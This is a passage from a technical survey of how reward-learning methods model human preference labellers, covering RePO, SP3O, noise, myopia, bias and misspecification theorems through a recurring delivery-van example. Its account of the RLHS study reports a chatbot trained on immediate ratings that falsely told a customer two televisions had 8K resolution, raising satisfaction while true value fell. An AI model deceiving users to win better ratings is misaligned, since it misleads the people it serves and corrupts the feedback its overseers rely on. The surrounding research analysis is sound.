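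The argument for using it has changed, however. A language model's next state is just the old text plus the new text, so a learner cannot mistake a bad policy for bad luck. Kim and colleagues instead rely on the psychological research mentioned earlier on how people imagine continuations and alternatives.

If people judge unfinished text in this way, a labeller has to know both how the model that wrote it would continue and what the best continuation would be. In the experiments, GPT-5-mini scored four models' complete responses to general questions, and a program checked the final answers to mathematics problems, so no one had to imagine a continuation.

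RePO's lead over DPO on the MATH benchmark, 65.5% to 56.7% with a 4-billion-parameter model, may be overstated. DPO reached 63.7% with a model of the same size in another experiment in the same paper, and RePO's lead over that score is less than 2 points. In the mathematics experiments, Kim and colleagues also tuned the training settings only for RePO and its variant, and gave them a learning rate ten times that of the other methods.

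The variant, which has no access to the behaviour policy, solved 65.7% of the MATH problems, slightly more than RePO. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of general responses, knowing the policy helped a little. After a correction for length, RePO won 55.1% of comparisons and the variant won 51.7%. KTO, the method based on loss aversion, won 52.3%, and DPO won 32.9%.

In one experiment that did involve unfinished text, Kim and colleagues cut the last 16 to 80 tokens (word fragments) from correct solutions, labelled the shortened versions as worse than the originals and added these pairs to the training data. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, this raised DPO's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 72.6% to 77.7%. RePO's score hardly changed, from 80.5% to 80.3%. Kim and colleagues infer that RePO already treats unfinished solutions as worse. That is plausible, but RePO also had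 less room to improve.

### Foreseeing only the policy on show

Assmus and colleagues remove the optimal policy from the model altogether. Their method, SP3O, published in August 2026, scores a segment of L steps as

rewards before the last step + γ^(L−1) × estimated Q^π of the last step

with earlier rewards discounted in the usual way. Here π is the policy that produced the clip, and the labeller's estimate may be wrong by up to a fixed amount ν. (The paper prints the regret model's formula with the wrong sign, so that it appears to favour the segment with more regret.)

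SP3O subtracts nothing for the starting position, so an agent gets full credit for starting somewhere good. For example, a delivery at R scores 9, while the only action at D scores 3. The regret model gives no credit for the starting position, and people in the delivery game fell between the two models.

Labels based on a mediocre policy can still produce a good one, because SP3O collects new clips and new labels as the policy improves. Suppose the van starts out crashing on 20% of its visits to R. Labels then favour the coin at J and delivering at R. As the van learns to deliver, its crash rate falls below 15%, and new labels at J begin to favour the road, without anyone having to know the best route at the start. But the van must keep visiting R while the labels at J discourage it. People must also keep supplying labels throughout training, which Assmus and colleagues acknowledge restricts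 SP3O to cases where feedback is easy to get.

#### How long the clips should be

A longer clip leaves less of the future for the labeller to imagine. Assmus and colleagues show that the labeller's error contributes at most γ^(L−1)ν to the error in estimating a policy's value. At γ = 0.99, this limit is 61% as large for a 50-step clip as for a single step. However, the labeller can view fewer long clips in a fixed time, and the bound on the resulting sampling error grows with the square root of L. The best length balances these two sources of error. In a simulated running task, it increased with the amount of footage the labeller could view, as the bound predicts.

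#### What the experiments tested

Assmus and colleagues compared SP3O on three simulated robots with three methods that use preferences between whole trajectories. They tried SP3O with segments of 5, 20 and 50 steps. For every robot, at least one of these versions beat all three competing methods on the longest tasks.

The simulated labeller was unusually well informed, because it estimated the future from the reward that the agent actually went on to collect in that run. It answered each question 50 times so that the program could estimate a preference probability. In a second experiment, SP3O trained a language model to produce less toxic text by comparing sentences. A toxicity detector scored each sentence separately, with no estimate of what would follow. These results support learning from short segments, but they don't test whether people judge clips as SP3O assumes. The researchers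 also didn't compare SP3O with any regret-based method.

### When the labeller's forecast is wrong

SP3O needs a roughly correct forecast. Marklund and Van Roy's bootstrapped return model also adds an estimate of the future return to the rewards in the clip, but this estimate may be badly wrong because the learner fits it separately. The estimate doesn't have to correspond to any particular policy.

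This changes what the van learns from a pessimistic labeller. Suppose the labeller again expects crashes on 20% of visits to R. They value a clip of the road at 4 (−1 for the road plus the 5 they expect from R) and a clip of the coin at 5, so they prefer the coin. But they value the road followed by a delivery at 8, because that clip shows how the trip ends. If the labels cover whole trips as well as single steps, the learner can infer that the road's reward is −1 and that the labeller expects only 5 from R. It can then plan with the rewards alone and send the van down the road to deliver. A learner that interpreted the same single-step labels as action regret would choose the coin.

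The van should ignore the pessimism only if it can learn to deliver. If it will crash on 20% of visits however it is trained, the labeller was right to favour the coin. The learner then has to account for this crash rate when it plans, because the rewards don't include it.

Marklund and Van Roy also show that their model still works when labellers judge in other ways. If people follow partial return, an estimate of 0 fits their choices. If they follow action regret with correct beliefs, the learner can treat the optimal advantages as rewards, again with an estimate of 0, and this preserves the optimal policies. This flexibility requires learning a second function from the same labels.

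### The models compared

| Model | Policy assumed after the clip | Baseline subtracted | What the labeller must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | None | None | The rewards in the clip |
| Regret | Optimal | Best possible return from the start | The best behaviour from every state in the clip |
| Belief-based | The one the labeller expects after training | That policy's return from the start | What the agent will be able to do once trained |
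| Policy-labelled preference learning | The one that produced the clip | Best possible return from each state | The best behaviour, and the habits of whoever produced the clip |
| RePO | The language model that wrote the text | Best possible return from each point in the text, after the penalty for leaving the reference model | The best way to continue, and how the writer would continue |
| SP3O | The one that produced the clip | None | Roughly how well that policy will do next |
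| Bootstrapped return | Any, or none in particular | None | The rewards in the clip; the forecast may be wrong |

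## Noisy, short-sighted and biased labellers

Most preference models assume that labellers make only random errors, which become rarer as the difference between two clips grows. Real labellers may also look only a step ahead, misunderstand the task or share a bias. The damage depends mainly on whether most labels still favour the better option.

Suppose again that a labeller compares two one-step clips, one of the van taking the road (regret 0) and one of it taking the coin (regret 3). The learner assumes that the labeller is far-sighted, with β = 1. If a share p of the labels favours the road, the learner infers a regret gap of log[p/(1 − p)], which is 3 when p is 95.3%.

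### Random errors

At β = 0.5, the labeller prefers the road with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.5 × 3)) = 0.818. They now err 18% of the time instead of 5%, but more data compensates. A learner that follows the majority will be wrong 4.5% of the time with five labels, and only about once in 7,000 times with 25. The learner infers a gap of 1.5 instead of 3, but this does no harm because every other gap also halves and the options stay in the same order.

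Learning from noisy labels takes more of them. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Boltzmann noise reversed 33.6% of 300,000 simulated labels. The results followed the same scaling trend as with clean labels, though less tightly, and the accompanying theory predicts that trend only with more comparisons than clean labels require. Noise does more damage when the number of labels is limited. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* tested its repair method with β halved, which lowers labellers' accuracy from 90% to 75% on a pair they would otherwise get right 90% of the time. The method did worse with β halved, but reducing β by about a tenth had made no difference. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) had earlier found that two learning algorithms often performed poorly on simulated robots when the labels contained Boltzmann noise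 or when a tenth of them were wrong.

A learner that assumes too high a β also becomes overconfident. Suppose it starts undecided between "the road is better by 3" and "the coin is better by 3", and the first label favours the coin. If it correctly assumes β = 0.5, it becomes 82% sure of the coin, but if it assumes β = 1, it becomes 95% sure. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) concluded that overestimating β is particularly harmful and that estimating it from the person's feedback helps.

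A developer cannot estimate β from preferences alone, because doubling β has the same effect as doubling every reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that the developer also needs a calibration reward function, which in practice means some comparisons where the developer already knows how much the labeller values each option.

### Uneven noise

With a fixed β, Boltzmann noise varies between pairs only with the size of the gap between the two options. If β changes with the situation, the difficulty of the comparison or the person, the noise can differ even when the gap is the same.

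Uneven noise can change the best plan even when the labeller is usually right. Suppose a labeller who judges single steps by partial return favours the coin over the road by 3, and a delivery at R over the only action at D by 6. The learner concludes from these gaps that the road route is better by 3. If β is 0.4 in both comparisons, the gaps shrink to 1.2 and 2.4, and the road still wins. But if β is 0.4 only in the second comparison, perhaps because R and D look so different, the learner infers gaps of 3 and 2.4 and sends the van for the coin. More labels would only make the learner more confident in this mistake, even though the labeller chose the step with the higher reward more than 90% of the time in both comparisons.

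Regret labels are less vulnerable, because a direct comparison of the two turnings shows which is better at any positive β. The problem returns when the evidence is indirect. Suppose a third option at J has a regret of 5, and labellers compare it with the road at β = 0.3 and with the coin at β = 1. The road then appears better than the third option by 1.5 and the coin appears better than it by 2, so the coin appears better than the road.

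#### Close calls

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested the effect of concentrating errors in close comparisons. He trained reward models on a public set of human preferences between chatbot responses, after swapping some of the labels. Random swaps halved the average score difference between preferred and rejected responses when they reached 16% of labels for a small model and 33% for a larger one. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the smallest differences nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while swapping the 30% with the largest differences left it mostly intact.

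This probably overstates the danger from human labellers, because Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, whereas people who find a pair hard to judge should give a more even mix of answers. More worryingly, he found that the damage is hard to see. With 10% of labels swapped at random, accuracy on pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points. With half the labels swapped, choosing the highest-scoring of many responses was no better than choosing at random, yet the reward model's scores kept rising with the number of candidates.

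Wu also asked 50 people to choose between chatbot responses and then justify their choices. On a fifth of the trials, the justification page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of these swaps. This suggests that people hold many of these preferences weakly, but it doesn't measure how often labels are wrong, because the swaps came after the choice.

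Boltzmann choice also predicts that errors disappear when one option is much better. But when survey participants in *PreferenceNet* (2021) applied a simple definition of fairness, some uncertainty remained even in the clearest cases. The variant described earlier, with a fixed share of random answers, allows for this uncertainty, but the developer must know or estimate the share.

#### Differences between people

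If several labellers share goals, a learner can estimate how reliable they are relative to each other. Suppose one prefers the road 95.3% of the time and another 81.8%. Their log odds are 3 and 1.5, so the first has twice the β of the second, whatever the true regrets are. *Relatively Rational* estimates the options' values and these ratios together, but relies on the labellers valuing the options alike. If they don't, the method may treat a disagreement about goals as unreliability.

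An annotator's reliability is harder to estimate from two-option questions. *REALM* (2026) trains a language model on annotators' answers while learning a reliability score for each annotator, without seeing any correct answers. It ranked the annotators correctly in all 15 tests. The most reliable annotator had a true score of 0.9, which it estimated at between 0.81 and 0.99 on four datasets with more than two options per question, but at only 0.28 on a dataset with two. Pairwise preferences also offer two options, so a developer can probably trust such a ranking more than the scores.

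A single score per person may also be too simple. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that a rater's labels change with their state while they work. If so, a developer would need to know who gave each answer, when, and under what conditions.

### Short-sighted labellers

Now suppose the labeller makes few random errors (β = 1) but multiplies the value of whatever happens after the clip by a factor g. They value the road at 9g − 1 and the coin at 2 + 3g, so the road's value minus the coin's is 6g − 3.

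| Labeller | Prefers the road | What the learner infers |
|---|---|---|
| Far-sighted, β = 1 | 95.3% | Road better by 3 |
| Far-sighted, β = 0.5 | 81.8% | Road better by 1.5 |
| g = 0.75, β = 1 | 81.8% | Road better by 1.5 |
| g = 0.5, β = 1 | 50% | No difference |
| g = 0.25, β = 1 | 18.2% | Coin better by 1.5 |
| g = 0, β = 1 | 4.7% | Coin better by 3 |

Mild myopia looks like random error in this comparison and does as little harm. Below g = 0.5 the labeller's preference reverses, and at g = 0.25 the labeller chooses the coin with probability 0.818. A learner that assumes no discounting infers that the coin is optimal, and more data makes it more certain. When eight of ten labels favour the coin, they are about 8,100 times as probable if the coin is better by 1.5 as if the road is better by 1.5. When 16 of 20 do, the factor is about 66 million.

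At g = 0, the labeller compares only the +2 and the −1, so the labels match the partial-return model. The match is exact for one-step clips that start in the same state. If the clips start in different states, a labeller who follows regret with g = 0 still compares each action with its alternatives, and so remains indifferent between a delivery at R and the only action at D.

#### What a correction requires

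Knowing g is not enough to undo the mistake. Suppose the learner knows that g = 0.25. The labeller would give the same labels if the reward were 1.25 for the road, 0 for a delivery and −20 for a crash, with the coin's route unchanged. A far-sighted van should take the coin under those rewards, for 5 instead of 1.25, but the road under the true rewards, for 8 instead of 5. Since the labels are the same in both cases, the learner needs other evidence about the rewards.

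A labeller may deliberately ignore the future. If people judge each step by its immediate reward, including steps from different states, the learner can recover the differences between rewards, do the planning itself and choose the road. This requires knowing that people are judging immediate rewards, and uneven noise can still cause errors.

Another option is to show more of the trip, which helps a labeller who hasn't thought about what comes next. It does not help one who sees the delivery but gives it only a quarter of its weight, because the whole trip by road is still worth 9g − 1 to them. A developer therefore has to know whether the labeller overlooks the later reward or discounts it.

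#### Evidence of myopia

In the delivery game, people weighted a clip's end value at roughly g = 0.94, but that game made looking ahead unusually easy.

Chatbot users have much less information to judge by. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that developers should optimise language models for users' well-being, points out that labellers usually compare responses within a single session. It contends that this rewards agreement and reassurance to the detriment of longer-term outcomes. The argument is plausible, but it concerns what the labels measure and doesn't estimate how strongly people discount the future.

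Simulations of "myopic" labellers can be misleading. Lee and colleagues use the word for a labeller who gives more weight to the end of a clip, as someone might after watching a video. At a discount of 0.25, this labeller scores the road followed by a delivery at −0.25 + 9 = 8.75 and the coin route at 0.5 + 3 = 3.5. The road's lead therefore grows from 3 to 5.25, whereas short-sightedness would shrink it. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) still uses this simulation, combined with random errors, skipped questions and ties. Good results on such labels do not show that a method can cope with people who neglect the future.

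### Mixed crowds

Most developers pool the labels of many people. Suppose 60% of the labels come from far-sighted people and 40% from fully myopic ones, all with β = 1. Together they prefer the road in 0.6 × 0.953 + 0.4 × 0.047 = 59% of comparisons, and the inferred regret gap shrinks from 3 to about 0.37. If the shares are reversed, they prefer the road in only 41% of comparisons, and the learner infers that the coin is better by 0.37.

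A far-sighted majority can still lose if its choices are noisier than the minority's. With β = 0.5 for the far-sighted people and 1 for the myopic ones, a crowd that is 55% far-sighted favours the road only 47% of the time.

Pooled labels don't show the split, because a crowd whose members agree completely but choose very noisily (β = 0.12) would also favour the road 59% of the time. Asking each person the same question twice would distinguish the two cases. People would repeat their answer 91% of the time in the mixed crowd and 52% in the noisy one. A learner therefore needs data on which labels came from the same person. It could then separate the two groups, but it would still need some basis for following the far-sighted one.

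Lin and Brown prove that if one group supplies a large enough share of the labels, the learned scores rank all the options as that group does. The threshold depends on how many options lie between those the groups disagree about, and is one half when there are only two options. They also trained a reward model on simulated preferences in which the majority contributed ten times as much data as the others. The model gave too much reward to the behaviour the majority favoured, but still rated safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour because everyone agreed on that.

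Human crowds may be split less neatly. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested several learning methods on crowd-sourced labels for simulated robot tasks, and none predicted the labels well. Choosing which questions to ask had often helped with simulated labels, but with the crowd's labels it was no better than asking at random. The paper suggests that the crowd held several kinds of preference, although a wrong model of how individuals judge clips could produce the same result.

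### Errors that repeat

Boltzmann choice treats each answer as a fresh draw, so a labeller who picks the wrong option is likely to pick the right one next time, but a person with a fixed misunderstanding will keep making the same mistake. Lindner (2023), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argues that the usual picture of people as noisily rational and unbiased is too simple. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also acknowledge the assumption's limitations and refer readers to a 2024 paper by Tianchen Zhu and others for an overview.

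The model has survived partly because it is convenient. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that varying β moves the model smoothly from random to perfect choice, and that one can derive it by assuming that people must spend energy to find the best option. The paper nevertheless calls for richer models that include people's reasons for acting.

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) tries to keep some of the convenience of ordinary Boltzmann choice but spreads probability over whole policies instead of separate choices. It can therefore represent a person who makes the same mistake every time they reach a particular point. In the paper's experiments, this model predicted people's behaviour better than ordinary Boltzmann choice, but the researchers left learning rewards from it to future work. They also argue more generally that a learner cannot rely on a model to infer unknown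 rewards if the model cannot explain what people do when their rewards are known.

#### False beliefs about consequences

A labeller who wrongly believes that the road also leads to D will value the road at −1 + 3 = 2 and the coin at 5. They prefer the coin with probability 0.953, as a fully myopic labeller would. But the remedy is different, because showing this labeller where the road goes should correct the label.

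A labeller's false beliefs are especially harmful when the system in training can influence them. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied shopping chatbots that could see the features of three products when the customer couldn't. One version learned from ratings that a simulated customer gave straight after the conversation. As training progressed, satisfaction rose while the real value of the purchases fell. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution a customer required, when neither did.

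They instead simulate what happens after the purchase and show the evaluator the result before asking for feedback. To compare the two chatbots, they recruited 200 people, gave them requirements and asked them to rate the service twice, before and after they learned whether their product was suitable.

| Result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
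| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The researchers measured regret, in its everyday sense, by whether buyers chose to return the product. True utility was −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for no purchase and up to 1 for a suitable one, depending on the price. The chatbots' immediate ratings were almost identical, so they could not have shown which chatbot was better.

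With hindsight, the developer doesn't need to know what the labeller believes, but does need a model of what the person will do and what will follow. Liang and colleagues argue that this model can contain errors as long as the chatbot's answer doesn't influence the model's predictions, because the chatbot then gains nothing by raising false hopes. Checking a product's features is much easier than simulating the results of medical or career advice, and the researchers acknowledge that long chains of consequences will require more elaborate simulations. The human study shows that people's early ratings can be wrong, but it doesn't test the remedy with human training labels, because a language model supplied the training preferences.

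#### Judging by outcome

Hindsight also introduces a risk when outcomes depend on luck. Suppose ice at R makes the van crash on 20% of visits, however well anyone drives. The road is then worth 4 and the coin 5, as before, so a labeller who judges decisions should favour the coin.

Now suppose the labeller watches one complete trip by each route and judges by the result. The van makes its delivery on 80% of the road trips, and the labeller prefers those trips with probability 0.953. It crashes on the other 20%, and the labeller almost always prefers the coin. Each crash produces only one label against the road, however bad it is, so the labeller favours the road 76% of the time overall. A learner that assumes these labels reflect regret concludes that the road is better by about 1.2.

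A learner that knows people are judging outcomes can score each outcome separately and average the scores by how often the outcomes occur. It must also know how bad a crash is, which is hard to infer from these labels. At β = 1, a labeller would prefer the crashed trip to the coin trip about once in 24 million comparisons, so making the crash ten times as bad would not visibly change the data. Comparisons between several bad outcomes would be more informative.

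Automatic labels can avoid this mistake. Developers who train language models to reason often score an intermediate step by how many attempts continuing from it reach the correct answer. Kim and colleagues trace this practice to Math-Shepherd, a 2024 method. Averaging over many attempts reduces the effect of luck, but a good step may still score badly if the model making the attempts is too weak to finish the solution.

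#### Lack of expertise

A labeller who doesn't know what follows either turning might guess or go by the visible +2. Guessing adds random error, which leaves the order intact when enough other people know the answer. Going by the +2 consistently favours the coin. So the learner can't work out how to correct the labels just from knowing that a labeller has little expertise.

Expertise is hard to check when there is no agreed answer. The 50 people recruited online for Wu's study agreed with the existing labels for the chatbot responses 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers who built the dataset had agreed with their own annotators only 63% of the time. Some of this disagreement may reflect different tastes.

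In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by using questions with a known best answer. Their larger dataset covers 29 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, the tendency to rely too much on the first piece of information. They paired the best answer to each question with the most biased one and simulated labellers who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. They then trained a language model on these preferences and tested it on 2,900 new questions.

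| Training | Best answer chosen |
|---|---|
| None on these preferences | 42.4% |
| Fixed β (several values) | about 1.7% |
| β adjusted for each label | 67.6% |

No fixed β could have corrected the training, because it only rescales the inferred gap and leaves the biased answer ahead by three votes to one. Horter and colleagues instead asked another language model how likely it was that bias had influenced each choice, and lowered β for the choices where bias seemed likely. In the van example, suppose three labels favour the coin for every one that favours the road. If the learner uses β = 1 for the road labels and 0.1 for the coin labels, it infers that the road is better by about 1.6. Any β below a third for the coin labels would put the road ahead.

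The remedy therefore requires already having something close to the right answer. Compared with the fixed β, performance improved by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judging model identified with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most one point for the four on which its accuracy was below 55%. The researchers also used 20 annotated examples of each bias to correct the judge when its judgements were consistently reversed, and used known answers to decide how sharply to lower β.

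All the labels were simulated, so the experiment could not show how often human labellers make these mistakes. It also began with questions on which the majority was wrong by design. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism, and they defend it only for biases that psychologists have documented well. If most labellers send the van for the coin, the same adjustment would correct them if they had misread the map, but override them if they valued the coin more than the developer supposed.

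## How much error a wrong model of the human causes

No developer will ever have an exact model of how people choose, so we need to know how badly a slightly wrong model can distort the inferred rewards. Researchers have mostly studied this for inverse reinforcement learning, where the evidence is what a demonstrator does rather than what a labeller prefers. Better psychology will steadily improve the inferences if small errors in the model cause only small errors in the rewards. But if they can cause large ones, a developer could improve the model for years and still have no guarantee that the inferred rewards are accurate.

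### A test for robustness

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) studies a learner that is wrong about the process by which a demonstrator's reward function produces behaviour. The learner has unlimited data, so it knows exactly how often the demonstrator takes each action. It picks a reward function that would have produced this behaviour if its assumed process were the real one. Its model is robust to the mistake if every reward function it might pick has the same optimal policies as the true one.

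A stricter version of the test requires the two reward functions to rank all policies in the same order. This matters when the best policy can't be achieved. Suppose a driver follows Boltzmann choice with β = 0.1 at J but takes more care at R, where β = 0.2. A learner that assumes β = 0.1 everywhere correctly infers a regret of 3 for the coin, but infers 40 for a crash instead of 20. The optimal policy under both the true and the inferred rewards is to take the road and deliver. But suppose the van will crash on 10% of its visits to R however we train it. Taking the road then loses 2 on average under the true rewards and 4 under the inferred ones, while the coin loses 3 under both, so the inferred rewards wrongly rank the coin above the road.

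### Perfect and noisy demonstrators

A learner that assumes perfect competence fails even the easier test, whatever mistake the human makes. It treats the actions it sees in a state as exactly the optimal ones, so it infers a single set of optimal policies from each pattern of behaviour, and any departure from optimal behaviour leads it to a wrong set. For example, a Boltzmann driver with β = 1 takes the coin on 4.7% of trips, and this learner concludes that the coin is as good as the road. It ignores how rarely the driver takes the coin, because an optimal agent may choose between equally good actions in any proportion.

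The Boltzmann model is much more robust. Skalse and Abate prove that it recovers the right optimal policies from any demonstrator who takes every action at least occasionally and takes the optimal actions most often. The pattern of errors doesn't matter, so the learner was still right about the best route even though the driver took more care at R. On the stricter test, the model is robust only to a wrong β that is the same in every state, because that only rescales every regret.

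The maximum-entropy model likewise passes the stricter test only for a wrong temperature α. Confusing it with Boltzmann choice can reverse a conclusion, even though both models describe a noisy but competent agent. Suppose one turning leads to a car park with a single free space, and another leads to a car park with two equally good spaces but gives 0.5 less reward. At α = 1, a maximum-entropy driver gets a bonus of log 2, or about 0.69, for having a choice of spaces, and so takes the second turning 55% of the time. A learner that assumes Boltzmann choice concludes that the second turning is better.

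### Potential shaping and the discount factor

All three models share a blind spot. Potential shaping, the change of reward that hid the effect of the roadworks earlier, assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and replaces the reward for moving from s to s′ with

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Shaping adds γΦ(s′) to the agent's reward when it enters s′ and subtracts Φ(s′) when it leaves, one step later. Discounted to the earlier step, that subtraction is γΦ(s′), so the two terms cancel. Only −Φ(s) for the current state remains, and it can't affect the agent's choice because it is the same for every action. An observer therefore can't tell from the agent's behaviour whether the rewards contain shaping.

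Failing to detect reward shaping is harmless in the original task if the learner has the right discount factor, γ. If γ is wrong, the two terms that shaping adds to the reward no longer cancel. Skalse and Abate prove that a model that cannot detect shaping is not robust to any error in γ, however small, unless the agent's actions don't affect its next state.

For example, suppose the van's driver has β = 1 and a discount factor of 0.95. The road is worth 7.55 and the coin 4.85, so the driver takes the road 93.7% of the time. If the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.94, both reward functions below fit this behaviour perfectly.

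| | Road | Deliver | Crash | Coin | Action at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | −1 | 9 | −11 | 2 | 3 |
| Modest candidate | −0.94 | 9 | −11 | 2 | 3 |
| Extreme candidate | 281.06 | −291 | −311 | 2 | 3 |

With a factor of 0.94, the road is worth 7.52 and the coin 4.82 under both candidates, which matches the driver's gap of 2.7. But if the van later plans with the correct factor of 0.95, the road is worth 281.06 − 276.45 = 4.61 under the extreme candidate and the coin is worth 4.85, so the van goes for the coin.

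The smaller the error in γ, the more extreme the rewards must be to reverse the choice. If the error is Δ, a potential of x at R changes the value of the road by Δ times x. Here x has to exceed 276, but if the learner had assumed 0.9 instead of 0.94, x would only have to exceed 60.

The harm also depends on how the developer uses the rewards. If the van plans with the same wrong discount factor of 0.94, both candidates send it down the road, because the learner chose them to make the driver's favourite actions look best. The error matters when the developer infers rewards with one discount factor and plans with another, or wants to know what the driver values rather than just copy the route.

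A companion theorem covers mistakes about where actions lead. Suppose a driver can stay put for a reward of 0 or enter a tunnel that comes out at the beach 60% of the time and at a quarry 40% of the time. Either exit ends the trip and gives a reward of 1. The driver's choice depends only on the tunnel's average reward, which is 1. If the learner thinks the two exits are equally likely, it can explain the behaviour with rewards of 1 and 1, but also with −9 for the beach and 11 for the quarry, since both pairs average 1. Under the real odds, the second pair averages −5.4 + 4.4 = −1, which makes the tunnel look worse than staying put.

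### How large the error can be

The 2023 test is all or nothing. The 2023 paper predicts that a nearly correct discount factor would at least produce similar optimal policies, but leaves the question open. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) answers it by measuring the distance between the inferred and true reward functions.

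Ordinary distance is a poor measure of how differently two reward functions rank policies. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 changes the numbers a lot but leaves the ranking the same. If all the rewards are very small, reversing their signs barely changes the numbers but reverses the ranking. Skalse and Abate therefore replace each reward function with the smallest one that differs from it only by shaping or by moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action. They then scale each result to length 1 and take half the ordinary distance between the two. A distance of 0 means that the two reward functions rank all policies identically, and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart. A small distance guarantees that optimising one reward function will lose little under the other.

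By this measure, a wrong β causes no error. But with any error in γ or in the dynamics, Skalse and Abate can't guarantee a distance below 0.5, so in the worst case the learner may do no better than by picking a reward function at random.

Small changes in the observed behaviour can also provably cause large errors. A driver who barely prefers the road may take it 50.1% of the time. If the learner estimates 49.9% instead, it will conclude that the driver prefers the coin. Assuming that the rewards are large doesn't help, because large rewards may consist almost entirely of shaping and still reflect only a weak preference. The theorem covers every model in which behaviour varies smoothly with the rewards, including Boltzmann choice.

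### When a bias is informative

Before these theorems, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, had studied the problem in experiments with simulated demonstrators, because an experimenter can't assign biases to real people or check an inference against their true rewards. They created each bias by changing the equation that a perfect planner uses to compute values. Some demonstrators chose noisily. Others overestimated their control over random events, expected good or bad luck, felt losses more than gains, or cared mainly about the best moment of a trip. Three more were short-sighted. One discounted the future heavily, one planned only a fixed number of steps ahead, and one used hyperbolic discounting, which discounts the near future more steeply than the far future.

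The learner started with a list of possible reward functions and updated their probabilities as it observed the demonstrator's actions. In 20 random tasks with ten states each, it was given the demonstrator's exact bias. With enough data, it inferred the rewards better from a biased demonstrator than from a perfectly rational one, for at least one strength of every bias except loss aversion. The results were similar in a small icy grid with holes.

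Worse behaviour can be better evidence about rewards, because a perfect planner does the same thing under many different rewards and a biased one may not. Suppose we don't know whether a delivery is worth 7 or 12. A far-sighted driver takes the road in both cases, so we learn nothing from watching them. A driver who discounts at 0.5 values the coin at 3.5 and the road at 2.5 or 5, so they take the coin if the delivery is worth 7 and the road if it is worth 12. But a driver who ignores the future completely always takes the coin, so we learn nothing about the delivery from them either. Noise can also help, as it can with preference labels. Chan and colleagues prove that in some tasks we can learn nothing about the rewards from a rational agent's behaviour, but everything from a Boltzmann agent's.

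The researchers found the same effect in a driving simulation, where a car had to merge between two others and the learner had to work out how much the driver cared about speed. There were four possibilities, so guessing would give the right one a probability of 25%. The second column of the table converts the learner's average logarithmic penalty into a probability, as in the delivery game. The last two columns come from another method that produces a single estimate of the rewards.

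| Driver's planning horizon | Probability of the true answer | Similarity to the true rewards (maximum 1) | Return when a car optimises the estimate (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 50% | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 steps | 44% | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 steps | 25% | 0.350 | 0.856 |

With a horizon of seven steps, drivers merged in much the same way whatever they cared about. With shorter horizons, those who cared most about speed went off the road to overtake. The estimates in the last two columns probably look better than they should, because the search for them started at the true rewards.

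All of this depends on knowing the bias. When the learner assumed Boltzmann choice instead, it often did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial probabilities. For example, if a delivery is worth 7 and the short-sighted driver takes the coin, a learner that assumes far-sightedness will conclude that a delivery is probably worth less than 6.

An approximate model recovered much of the loss. In many cases the learner did better than under the Boltzmann assumption when it assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength. It even did better when it modeled a fixed horizon as heavy discounting, or the reverse. This seems to conflict with the theorem that no error in γ is tolerable, but in the random tasks the learner considered only 64 reward functions, all of which gave a reward of 0 in seven of the ten states. That leaves little room for candidates like the one that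 gave a reward of 281.06 for taking the road.

### A bound for better-behaved cases

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove both a pessimistic result and an optimistic one. The pessimistic result applies to actions on a continuous scale, such as steering angles. For any set of demonstrations, they can construct a demonstrator who is almost identical to the learner's model in every state, and for whom the observed actions are the most likely ones, but whose true rewards are very far from the inferred ones. They do this by giving the demonstrator a strong liking for a tiny interval around each action in the data. The intervals are so narrow that they hardly affect the overall policy, but they contain every action the learner observes. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, since someone who often steers at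 one exact angle should also steer at angles close to it.

The optimistic result is a bound for cases where a few numbers, or parameters, describe the unknown rewards:

expected squared error in the parameters ≤ (2/c) × D

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's real policy and the policy the learner would predict from the true rewards, averaged over the states the demonstrator visits. The number c measures how sharply the probability of the observed behaviour falls as the parameters move away from the best fit.

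The case of unlimited data shows why such a bound holds. The learner picks the parameters that make the behaviour most probable. The true parameters fit worse than a perfect model by D per action, so the learner's choice can fit better than they do by at most D. If the fit worsens quickly with distance from the learner's choice, the true parameters can't be far from it.

The assumption about c is strong. In a two-way Boltzmann choice with β = 1, where the unknown is the gap in value between the options, 2/c is about 34 if the gap can be as large as 2.7. If the gap can be as large as 20, as it is between a delivery and a crash, 2/c is about a billion, because a demonstrator who almost never errs reveals very little about the size of the gap.

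Hong and colleagues also show that D shrinks to 0 as the learner's discount factor approaches the demonstrator's. For the van, with discount factors of 0.94 and 0.95, their formula gives an upper bound on D of about 147, while the actual value is below 0.0002. So a small enough bias does little harm when the assumptions hold, but the bound is too loose to predict how much harm it does.

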